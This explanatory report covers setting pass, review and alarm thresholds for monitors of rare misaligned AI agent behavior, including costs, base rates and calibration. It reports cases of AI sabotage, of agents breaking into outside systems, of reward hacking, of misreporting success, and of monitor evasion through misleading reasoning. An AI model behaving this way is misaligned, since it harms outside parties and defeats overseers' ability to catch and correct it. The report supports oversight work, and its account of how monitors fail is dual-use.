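# Selective classification and abstention thresholds for monitors of rare misaligned AI behavior

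## What a monitor that can abstain does

AI developers increasingly run their systems as agents, programs that work on a task for minutes or hours, running code and reading files with nobody watching most of the time. Occasionally an agent's behavior is misaligned, meaning that its developer did not intend it and would not accept it. For example, the agent may deceive the person it works for or quietly sabotage the work. A monitor is a classifier that reads what the agent did and returns a score for how likely the behavior is to be misaligned.

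The simplest way to act on a monitor's score is to either let the agent's work pass or stop it. Selective classification adds a third option, in which the monitor abstains. It sends the case, undecided, to a second stage, which is either a stronger model or a human reviewer. Each decision applies to a session, meaning one complete run of an agent on one task. A session that actually contains the misaligned behavior is a positive, and every other session is benign.

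### What the monitor reads

Many monitors are language models that read the transcript of a session, which includes the agent's messages, its commands and often its chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts). These monitors are easy to set up because their instructions are plain text, but they are expensive to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of running the system.

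An activation probe is a monitor that uses less compute. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the probe is a small classifier trained on them. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, adds up the products and averages the sums over all tokens. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built their probes to detect users asking the Gemini model for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are misuse by a person, whereas misalignment is a fault in the model, but probes work the same way in both cases.

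The two kinds of monitor do not catch the same cases. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers reward hacking, a common fault in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The company's probes caught instances that monitors reading the chain of thought missed. Developers can also stack monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with activation probes as the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally a human response.

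### From a score to a decision

To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold and acts on every session above it. But a long session may produce hundreds of scores, one for each step or token, so the operator first needs a rule for combining them. Averaging them can hide one bad action among hours of ordinary work. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives every harmless session many chances to set off the monitor. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each step independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets thresholds on whole sessions because one false flag is enough to interrupt a benign session.

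A monitor can rank cases well and still be useless at the threshold its operator can tolerate. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it has just read. The probe scored 0.92 out of 1 on the usual measure of ranking, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. But at a threshold Gao had fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. That sample is below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set for a firm conclusion, but the result still shows how little a ranking measure can reveal about performance at the threshold an operator uses.

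A monitor that can abstain needs two thresholds instead of one. Below the pass threshold, the monitor passes the session. Above the alarm threshold, it raises an alarm, and the operator stops the session or treats it as misaligned without further review. Between the two, it abstains and escalates the session. Kramár and colleagues use the same rule for their probes, with a prompted language model deciding the cases in the middle. If the two thresholds are equal, the monitor decides every case itself.

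### The selective classifier

The standard definition of a selective classifier goes back to El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). This report uses the form in Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which defines it as a pair (f, g). The classifier f assigns a label to every case x, and the selection function g determines whether to use that label. The output is f(x) when g(x) = 1 and "don't know" when g(x) = 0. For a monitor, f labels a session benign or misaligned, and g is 0 when the session's score falls between the two thresholds.

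Two quantities describe how such a pair performs:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E stands for the average over all sessions, y for the true label, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how bad it is to answer f(x) when the truth is y. Coverage is the share of sessions the monitor decides itself, and selective risk is the average loss on those sessions. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate on the sessions the monitor decides. Escalating the doubtful sessions usually lowers selective risk, but it also lowers coverage.

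The idea of abstaining is much older than language models. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces it to work by Chow in 1957. The older literature calls it a "reject option", where rejecting a case means declining to judge it, not blocking it. In the model from Chow's better-known 1970 paper, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes it, every wrong answer and every abstention carries a penalty. The best strategy abstains whenever the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for abstaining.

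In 2010 El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the name "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage directly. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), they did so because in many applications nobody can say how large the penalty for an abstention should be. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car, where it is hard to set a penalty for handing control back to the driver.

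Their 2017 paper applied the method to deep neural networks. They took a trained network, ranked its answers by confidence, and used a labelled sample to choose a cutoff that would keep the error rate below a target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time without abstention. With abstention, they could guarantee a 1% error rate while the network still classified 78% of the images. On the larger ImageNet collection, they guaranteed a 2% error rate while the network classified almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.

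Franc and colleagues proved that an operator gets the same form of rule by setting explicit penalties for errors and abstentions and minimizing the total, by maximizing coverage under a limit on risk, or by minimizing risk at a required coverage. The rule ranks cases by expected loss and abstains above a cutoff. Only the method for finding the cutoff differs, so an operator can start from whichever quantity is easiest to state.

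These image experiments had several advantages that a monitor for misaligned behavior lacks. The classes in CIFAR-10 were equally common, every image had a settled label, all mistakes counted equally, and about 5,000 labelled images were available for choosing the cutoff.

### A running example

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a month, and 100 of them are positives. Its monitor flags sessions that score above a threshold. At one threshold, it flags 80 of the positives and 1% of the benign sessions.

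| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,079 | 989,921 | 1,000,000 |

The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of all sessions that are positives, here 0.01%. The miss rate is the share of positives that the monitor passes, here 20%, and the recall is the remaining 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of benign sessions that score above the threshold, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are positives, here 80 of 10,079, or 0.8%. A reviewer who opens flagged sessions at random will therefore read about 125 benign ones for every positive.

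### Why rare misbehavior is a hard case

The precision is low mostly because positives are rare. If half of all sessions were positives, the same monitor, with the same miss rate and false alarm rate, would have a precision of almost 99%. Some misbehavior is that common. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the runs it examined, across three open models and three benchmarks. Serious incidents are much rarer. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. To look for more, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe, which is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. That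 figure gives a sense of the scale at which these monitors have to work, but it is not an estimate of how common misalignment is in general, because it covers only one severe kind of event and the second stage did not read the other 472 million transcripts.

Few positives are known with certainty, either. The company in the running example sees only the bottom row of the table. It knows that the monitor flagged 10,079 sessions, and after review it may know which 80 of them were misaligned, but it doesn't know that the monitor missed another 20. Even a session that experts have studied closely can have a disputed label. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable contrary evidence, and it reclassified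 the behavior as misaligned. If a developer has only ten confirmed positives to test a monitor on, relabelling one of them moves the measured miss rate by about ten percentage points.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. A false alarm interrupts a harmless session and annoys whoever was waiting for it. A miss can lead to damage outside the company. In the worst of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Accuracy weights both errors equally, so a monitor that never flags anything scores 99.99% despite missing every positive, while the monitor in the running example scores about 99.0%. Any sensible loss for this problem has to weight a miss far more heavily than a false alarm, though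 it is hard to say by how much.

### What abstention changes

Under a plain two-way scheme, all 10,079 flagged sessions in the example would set off alarms, and the company would stop 9,999 harmless sessions each month to stop 80 harmful ones. Most operators would soon raise the threshold until the complaints stopped, and the monitor would miss more harmful sessions. If the monitor escalates the flagged sessions for review instead, the harmless work may be able to continue. At an assumed ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours a month, roughly the work of ten people. That is a lot of time, but a stronger model could do much of the reading, and operators would accept the reviews far more readily than ten thousand interrupted sessions.

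The monitor's coverage is now 99.0%. If every mistake counts equally, its error rate on the sessions it decides falls from about one in 100 to about one in 50,000. Because false positives now do less harm, the operator can also lower the pass threshold and send more borderline sessions to review, which is the main way abstention can reduce misses.

Abstention does not help catch the 20 positives below the pass threshold. The error rate improves only because of the benign sessions. Escalation also helps only if the second stage judges correctly, and the 80 positives it receives are mixed in with 9,999 harmless sessions that look suspicious.

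How many positives score below the threshold depends on why the monitor makes mistakes. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain: a case may be ambiguous, so that the classifier cannot tell which class it belongs to, or novel, meaning too different from anything in the training data. A middling score is a reasonable sign of ambiguity, but novelty is harder to detect from the score because a classifier can be confidently wrong about novel cases. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this type on its own incidents, they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as not real. If such a session scores below the pass threshold, it never reaches the second stage.

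## Setting the thresholds from costs and the base rate

The best values for the two thresholds depend on the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a review, and on the probability that a given session is positive. Calculating them takes a few lines. It is harder to convert the monitor's score into a usable probability, and to decide what to do when nobody can estimate the cost of a miss.

### The three-action rule

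Let p be the probability that a session is a positive, given what the monitor has read. A miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, a review costs R, and correct decisions cost nothing. Assume for now that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The expected cost of each action is then:

pass: pM

alarm: (1 − p)F

review: R

The operator should take the cheapest action. Passing costs no more than a review when pM ≤ R, and an alarm costs no more than a review when (1 − p)F ≤ R. Solving for p gives the two thresholds:

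pass if p ≤ R/M

alarm if p ≥ 1 − R/F

Sessions with p between the two thresholds go to review. This range exists only if R/M + R/F is below 1. Otherwise review is not worthwhile, and the operator should choose between passing and raising an alarm, with a single threshold at p = F/(F + M). Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, credits Pietraszek with an equivalent condition, that R must be below MF/(M + F). At the single threshold, passing and raising an alarm both have an expected cost of MF/(M + F), so this is the most that a perfect review can be worth.

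Chow's rule applies when misses and false alarms cost the same. If each costs 1 and an abstention costs t, the monitor abstains when p, the estimated probability of misaligned behavior, is between t and 1 − t. Under this rule, decisions are safer the further p is from 0.5, but that isn't true when the costs are unequal. With t = 0.05, Chow's rule passes a session with p = 0.01 as benign, but if a miss costs 100,000, passing that session has an expected cost of 1,000.

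The symmetric rule works worst on rare positives. Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, tested it on a data set with 42 negatives for every positive. Their classifier, which labels each case based on the most similar known cases, missed 49% of the positives when it had to label every case. With Chow's rule and t set to 0.3, it abstained on 24% of the positives and still missed 38%.

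### Costs in the running example

Suppose a miss costs the company M = 100,000, a false alarm F = 200 and a review R = 10. The pass threshold is 10/100,000 = 0.0001 and the alarm threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95. R/M + R/F is about 0.05, far below 1, so reviews are well worth having. Without them, the company would have to stop every session with p above about 0.002.

With the monitor from the running example, four simple policies have these monthly costs:

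| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 million |
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10.0 million |
| Stop all flagged sessions | 2,000,000 | 1,999,800 | 0 | 4.0 million |
| Review all flagged sessions | 2,000,000 | 0 | 100,790 | 2.1 million |

The three-action rule picks the option with the lowest cost. About 0.8% of flagged sessions are positives, which is between the two thresholds, so they should go to review. About 0.002% of the other sessions are positives, which is below the pass threshold of 0.01%, so they should pass. Passing everything costs the same as reviewing everything in this example only because the prevalence equals R/M.

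These percentages are averages over large groups, but the company sets the pass threshold by deciding whether to add the next session to the review queue. It should keep lowering the threshold as long as each further 10,000 reviews find at least one positive. Suppose that flagging 5% of benign sessions instead of 1% would catch ten more positives. The extra 40,000 or so reviews would cost 400,000 and prevent misses that would cost 1,000,000, so they would be worthwhile even though only one in 4,000 would find a positive. A company that looked only at the queue's overall precision would wrongly reject this change, because precision would fall from 0.8% to under 0.2%.

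### A reviewer who misses some positives

Now let the reviewer wrongly clear a share m of the positives. A review then has an expected cost of R + pmM, because the operator pays for the review and may still suffer the miss. Comparing this with the other two actions gives new thresholds:

pass if p ≤ R/((1 − m)M)

alarm if p ≥ (F − R)/(F + mM)

Zhang and Hu give general formulas in which abstaining on a positive can cost more than abstaining on a benign case. Setting those two costs to R + mM and R produces the same thresholds. With the costs above, they move as follows:

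| Share of positives the reviewer misses | Pass threshold | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.000101 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.000105 | 0.037 |
| 20% | 0.000125 | 0.0094 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.0038 |

A fallible reviewer hardly changes the pass threshold but sharply lowers the alarm threshold. With a perfect reviewer, the choice between a review and an alarm compares a cost of 10 for the review with some chance of losing 200 on a false alarm. If the reviewer can miss positives, the cost of a review must also include the expected cost of those misses. At p = 0.5 and m = 0.2, a review has an expected cost of 10,010, almost all of it from positives the reviewer would clear, while an alarm has an expected cost of 100. Even at p = 0.01, the alarm has the lower expected cost, at 198 compared with 210 for the review.

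In the running example, a reviewer who misses 20% would clear 16 of the 80 flagged positives. That raises the cost of reviewing flagged sessions by 1.6 million to 3.7 million, only slightly less than the 4.0 million for stopping them all. If the reviewer misses more than about 24%, stopping every flagged session, including the 9,999 harmless ones, becomes cheaper than reviewing them. A company that would refuse to do that, as most would, is treating either a false alarm as much more expensive than 200 or a miss as less expensive than 100,000. It would be better to correct the figure than to ignore the result.

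A single value of m also oversimplifies, because reviewers find some sessions harder than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to account for the expert's mistakes, so that it learns to decide more cases itself where the expert is less accurate. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) reports that the cost structure and the spread of ability among the experts both significantly affected how well such systems performed. A session that confuses the monitor may also confuse the reviewer for the same reason, and an m measured on easily recognized positives would then be too low for the sessions that the monitor escalates.

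### Correcting scores for the base rate

The thresholds apply to true probabilities, which a monitor's raw scores usually aren't. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so one in five sessions scored 0.2 is positive. If a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of positive and benign sessions, its scores are at best calibrated for a setting where half of all sessions are positive. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers often over-represent a rare disease in their training data, and notes that Bayes' rule can correct the probabilities without retraining.

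Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the correction in terms of odds, meaning p/(1 − p). If π₀ is the share of positives in the training data and π is the prevalence in use, then:

corrected odds = raw odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

If half of a monitor's training examples were positives, the last bracket equals 1. A raw score of 0.99 has odds of 99. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the corrected odds are 99/9,999, or about 0.0099, so the session has roughly a 1% chance of being a positive. The table shows the same correction for other scores, and the resulting action with a perfect reviewer and with one who misses 20% of positives.

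| Raw score | Corrected probability | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | Review | Review |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | Review | Alarm |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | Review | Alarm |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | Review | Alarm |
| 0.999995 | 0.95 | Alarm | Alarm |

The same arithmetic works for a yes-or-no flag. A flag's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the share of positive sessions the monitor flags divided by the share of benign sessions it flags. In the running example, that is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. The ratio would have to exceed 9,999 for a flag to be more likely right than wrong at this prevalence.

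Detectors tested on balanced data can fall far short of that. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines a malware detector that reads snapshots of computer memory and can abstain. It abstained on two of 43 snapshots, and its verdicts on the rest had a likelihood ratio of 1.41. Its precision was 69% in the test collection, where 61% of the snapshots contained malware. At a prevalence of 1%, its precision would be 1.4%, or about 70 false alarms for every true one. The sample is small, with 25 malware cases among the decided snapshots, but sampling error could not plausibly bring the ratio near the 99 needed at that prevalence.

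The correction assumes that only the proportions of the classes change, while the cases within each class look the same as before (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, 2021). Training on real positives and a random subset of ordinary sessions roughly meets this condition, but training on manufactured positives may not.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tests a case where the assumption fails. SMOTE, a common technique for rare classes, creates artificial positives by blending real ones. Correcting the resulting scores for the base rate did not improve their calibration. The average gap between score and observed frequency rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one data set it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. The artificial cases had changed what positives looked like as well as how common they were, so adjusting for proportions alone could not fix the scores. Refitting the scores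 to observed frequencies on held-out labelled data did fix them, but a monitor would need a supply of real positives to do this.

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in monitoring for misalignment. In *Just Ask Jev*, they tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of alignment failure. The average gap between Jev's probabilities and the observed frequencies was only 0.047 when they pooled the benchmarks, but 0.168 within a typical benchmark. They would expect a within-benchmark gap of 0.074 from chance alone if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Jev ranked the cases well, but its average probability missed the benchmark's true share of positives by a median of 0.125, which is over a thousand times the prevalence in the running example.

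Guo and colleagues also tried estimating the new base rate from the scores alone, but this made the decisions worse. Choosing the threshold from ten labelled cases raised the median F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.706 to 0.793. On the benchmarks with the most reliable labels, however, the ten-label threshold did slightly worse than the default of 0.5. Labelling ten random sessions also wouldn't work for an operator with one positive in 10,000 sessions, because all ten would almost certainly be benign.

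### Why extreme scores cannot be checked

Flores and colleagues point out that a score supports the right decision at a given threshold as long as cases scored above the threshold really do have a higher probability than it, and cases scored below it a lower one. An operator therefore doesn't need scores that are accurate elsewhere on the scale. For a monitor of rare misbehavior, though, labelled data are scarcest around the two thresholds.

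The alarm threshold of 0.95 needs a raw score of about 0.999995. If that score is accurate, the sessions with that score in a balanced test set should include one benign session for every 190,000 positives. No developer has nearly that many positives. A test set of 1,000 positives and 1,000 benign sessions is too small to distinguish a score of 0.999995 from one of 0.999, even though these scores correspond to corrected probabilities of 95% and 9%.

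Testing on benign sessions alone is easier but still not enough. Suppose the threshold catches half the positives, or 50 a month, and 95% of the sessions above it are positives. Then only two or three of the 999,900 benign sessions can score above it. A test on 10,000 benign sessions would almost certainly produce no false alarms. But it would probably produce none even if the false alarm rate were ten times higher, in which case only about 66% of the alarms would be correct.

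The company can still check the threshold in use. Only about 53 sessions a month would score above it, so reviewers could read all of them for a few months before the company lets alarms stop sessions automatically. The pass threshold is harder to check because, near p = 0.0001, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 sessions to find ten positives, at a cost of 1,000,000. The alarm threshold for a fallible reviewer is much easier to check. With m = 0.2, it corresponds to a raw score of about 0.99, where reviewers should find nine or ten positives in 1,000 sessions.

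### Coarse scores and ties

So far the monitor's score could take any value, but a language model asked to rate its suspicion from 0 to 100 gives much coarser scores. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three models rate the quality of 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and most of their ratings were multiples of five. Because they used some values far more than others, the scale was equivalent to one with only 7 to 12 equally used levels.

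Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern when they asked six models how confident they were in their answers to test questions. For each model, the three most frequent values made up 78 to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. A top score like this cannot be treated as a probability of 0.999995, because it covers cases with very different probabilities.

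Tied scores also restrict where a threshold can go. Suppose the 40,000 sessions the company considered adding to the review queue all have the same score. The company must then add all of them or none, unless it picks some at random. If it has time for 10,000 more reviews, it can read a random quarter of the group and expect to find a quarter of the ten positives. The optimal rule of Franc and colleagues handles ties by accepting tied cases with a fixed probability. This meets the budget exactly, but it cannot recover the information a finer score would have carried. The problem is severe for some AI monitors. *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* (Chally and Jenish, 2026) found that including numeric score bands in the prompt left some monitors with no usable threshold at a false alarm rate below 80%.

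Rounding probabilities to a few levels barely changes ranking measures. When Guo and colleagues rounded Jev's probabilities to nine levels, its ranking score on one set of human-labelled responses fell only from 0.971 to 0.962. But nine levels may be useless to an operator who needs to separate the top 0.1% of sessions from the top 1%.

The operator can average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single number the model writes. The operator can also ask the model several times and average its answers. Gondara and colleagues note that either method would make the scores effectively continuous, though they did not test this. Dai and Wang got more informative confidence ratings from a scale of 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100 with every model they tried. Whichever scale the operator uses, they should treat the written number only as a label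 for a group of sessions, and they still have to find out how many sessions in each group are positives.

### When nobody can state the cost of a miss

R is easy to estimate from the reviewers' time, and F from complaints and lost work. M is another matter. It has to cover everything from a deleted file to a break-in at another company, and Franc and colleagues note that costs may not even share a unit. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With a perfect reviewer, the monthly totals, in millions, would then be:

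| Policy | M = 10,000 | M = 100,000 | M = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass everything | 1.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Review everything | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Stop all flagged sessions | 2.2 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Review all flagged sessions | 0.3 | 2.1 | 20.1 |

If the company assumes a miss costs 100,000 and it actually costs 10,000, reviewing the flagged sessions is still the best of the four policies. If a miss actually costs 1,000,000, the company loses about 10 million a month compared with reviewing everything. Reviewing everything becomes the better policy when a miss costs more than about 500,000.

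A tenfold error in M moves the pass threshold tenfold. On the raw scale of a monitor trained on half positives, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.09 if M is ten times higher and to 0.91 if it is ten times lower. The alarm threshold doesn't depend on M if the reviewer is perfect, but with m = 0.2 it ranges from about 0.001 to 0.09 over the same range of M. A tenfold error in the prevalence moves the raw pass threshold just as far, because the threshold depends essentially on the product of the prevalence and M. An operator should therefore check how accurate the base rate estimate is before debating the cost of a miss.

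Zhang and Hu propose a way to set thresholds without specifying costs. They choose the thresholds that maximize the mutual information between the decisions and the true labels. Passing everything gives no information about the labels, so the method never chooses to do that, however rare the positives are. On the data set with 42 negatives per positive, it missed 19% of the positives, half the share that Chow's rule missed. But the chosen thresholds still imply a cost for a miss, and that cost depends on how rare the positives are and how well the classifier separates them from the negatives, not on how much damage a miss does.

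Another option is to maximize coverage under a limit on selective risk, which Franc and colleagues call the bounded-improvement model. This doesn't require R, but the limit is easy to get wrong when positives are rare. The company could meet a maximum error rate of 0.1% by passing every session, because only 0.01% are positives. Weighting the errors by their cost solves this problem but requires M. If the company limits the expected loss to 2 per decided session and M is ten times higher than it assumed, the true loss is 20, and the company can't detect this from its own figures.

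The operator can instead limit the two kinds of error separately, without weighing one against the other. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) shows how to meet both limits with the fewest abstentions. It measures each error rate among the cases the classifier decides, which doesn't suit a monitor that only passes or escalates. In the running example, the company reviews all 80 flagged positives, so the monitor decides only the 20 positives it passes, and its error rate on those is 100% by construction. A limit on the share of all positives that the monitor passes makes more sense here. This limit doesn't involve M, but the operator needs enough known positives to measure that share, and a threshold that meets the limit on a small sample isn't guaranteed to meet it in future sessions.

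Each class can also have its own limit on abstentions. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) start with thresholds at the two ends of the score range and move them inward until the share of positives and the share of negatives between them are each below the limit for that class. On a data set where 8% of cases were positive, they compared this method with a single 30% limit on abstentions across all cases. Under the single limit, with both kinds of error weighted equally, the classifier abstained on 73% of the positives and caught 26% of the positives it classified. With a 30% limit for each class, it abstained on 28% of the positives and caught 83% of the rest.

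For a monitor, though, it makes little sense to limit the escalation of positives, since a competent reviewer will catch most of those escalated. The useful half of the method is the limit on escalating benign sessions. Since 99.99% of sessions are benign, the company can set this limit from ordinary unlabelled traffic by finding the score that only 1% of sessions exceed. It needs neither known positives nor M to do this. The limit controls the workload precisely but doesn't measure how many positives the company is missing.

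That is almost the same as fixing a review budget, which Franc and colleagues call the bounded-coverage model. If the company can afford 10,000 reviews a month, it reviews the 10,000 highest-scoring sessions and passes the rest. If the monitor never raises alarms by itself, the only possible error is a miss, so a wrong value of M doesn't change which sessions go to review. The method assumes only that the monitor ranks sessions correctly. If the monitor does raise alarms, the operator again has to weigh misses against false alarms.

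A budget still implies a cost for a miss, which an operator can work out afterwards. If the 1,000 lowest-scoring sessions in the review queue typically contain one positive, the company is paying 10,000 in reviews to find it and declining to pay slightly more to find the next one, so it is acting as if a miss cost about 10,000. A manager who cannot name a value for M may still be able to say whether 10,000 is far too low. The estimate is rough because it depends on a handful of positives, but it shows whether the budget is wrong by a factor of ten.

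A fixed budget also doesn't adjust when the base rate changes. If a new version of the agent misbehaves ten times as often, the monthly number of positives rises from 100 to 1,000. If someone noticed the change and updated the prevalence, the cost rule would lower the raw pass threshold from 0.5 to 0.09 and send far more sessions to review. Under the budget, the company would keep reading 10,000 sessions a month and miss more than 200 positives instead of about 20.

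## Finding examples of misaligned behavior to tune on

A company can use ordinary traffic alone to set a threshold that fits its review budget, but it needs labelled positives to find out how many positives score below it. In the running example, the company would have to read about 500,000 random sessions to find 50 positives. Reading only flagged sessions is much faster, but every positive found this way scored above the threshold, so a test on them would show a miss rate of zero. Developers therefore make most of their positives by instructing or training a model to misbehave. They then have to judge whether these examples resemble the behavior they are worried about.

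### What counts as a positive

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Applying that label requires knowing what the model believes and wants, and the paper describes three ways to get this wrong.

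Behavior that looks deceptive may be a learned reflex rather than an attempt to influence what someone believes. In one example, a model that summarized loan applications was rewarded in training for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or picked up a habit of wording, and a single transcript isn't enough to tell which. Researchers would have to vary what the monitor is likely to believe and see whether the model's behavior changes.

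The model may also be playing a role. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but described its posture and steady voice as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

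Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK prompts. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, Gemini's answer was a mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems:

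| Workaround | Advantage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model knows are false, whatever its intent | Easier to produce than strategic deception | Promising, but reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs blur these labels too |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Clear when the model states its intent | Sound for current models, but counts all unwritten deception as honest |
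| Train a model to lie or to hold a chosen belief | Supplies cases on demand | Useful, but researchers still have to check what the model believes |
| Study natural behavior | Actions reveal more than words | Often at least as hard to label, and may contain no strategic deception yet |
| Hope that detectors built on simple cases generalize | Has often worked in machine learning | May be true, but nobody can test it without the harder cases |

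They are still optimistic about studying agents in complex settings, where reward hacking already occurs, and about experiments that rule out role-play.

The critique matters less for monitors of actions that the operator wants to stop whatever the agent believed, such as disabling a log it was told to leave running. But the labelling problem still applies if the operator assumes that a monitor tuned on sabotage done on instruction or by reflex will also catch a model that sabotages for its own reasons.

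### Agents told or tempted to sabotage

The quickest way to get positive examples is to instruct an agent to sabotage its task. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* describes monitors tuned on transcripts from ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces from the UK AI Security Institute. The agents did ordinary programming work, and some also had secret instructions to do things such as download malware or insert a backdoor.

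These instructions turned out to be unreliable labels. Some agents ignored or refused them, and some agents without any such instruction cheated anyway, for example by creating fake software packages to make failing tests pass. The project used language models to find suspect labels and people to check many of them. This procedure overstates the accuracy of any monitor that is also a language model, because the monitor and the models that look for suspect labels are likely to miss the same cases. The post gives an example in which 4% of labels are wrong and the monitor would spot 60% of those errors, with an upper bound of about 0.8 percentage points on the inflation in accuracy. The inflation could be twice that, 1.6 points, if reviewers correct exactly the labels the monitor spots, because the monitor would then agree with every label in that 4% but be right about only 60% of them.

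An agent told to misbehave also tends to mention its instructions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found this when building MALT, a collection of labelled agent transcripts. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the model often wrote that the user had asked for this. METR had another model edit the reasoning, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". It had the same model edit all the other reasoning too, so that signs of editing would not reveal which transcripts contained sandbagging. The edits remove an obvious clue, but they also add a motive that the agent may never have had.

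A developer can instead create a situation that makes sabotage tempting and leave the choice to the agent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI company where the agent had objected to an experiment on a model's capacity for introspection and been overruled. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the experiment needed with zeros, let the training finish and reported success. It sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs.

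Nobody told these agents to sabotage anything, so the cases are closer to the behavior developers fear. But Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce this behavior, so its frequency in their runs is not a base rate. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. All 11 covert cases come from one scenario, so catching them all would show only that a monitor works in that scenario.

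### Hidden goals and written reasoning

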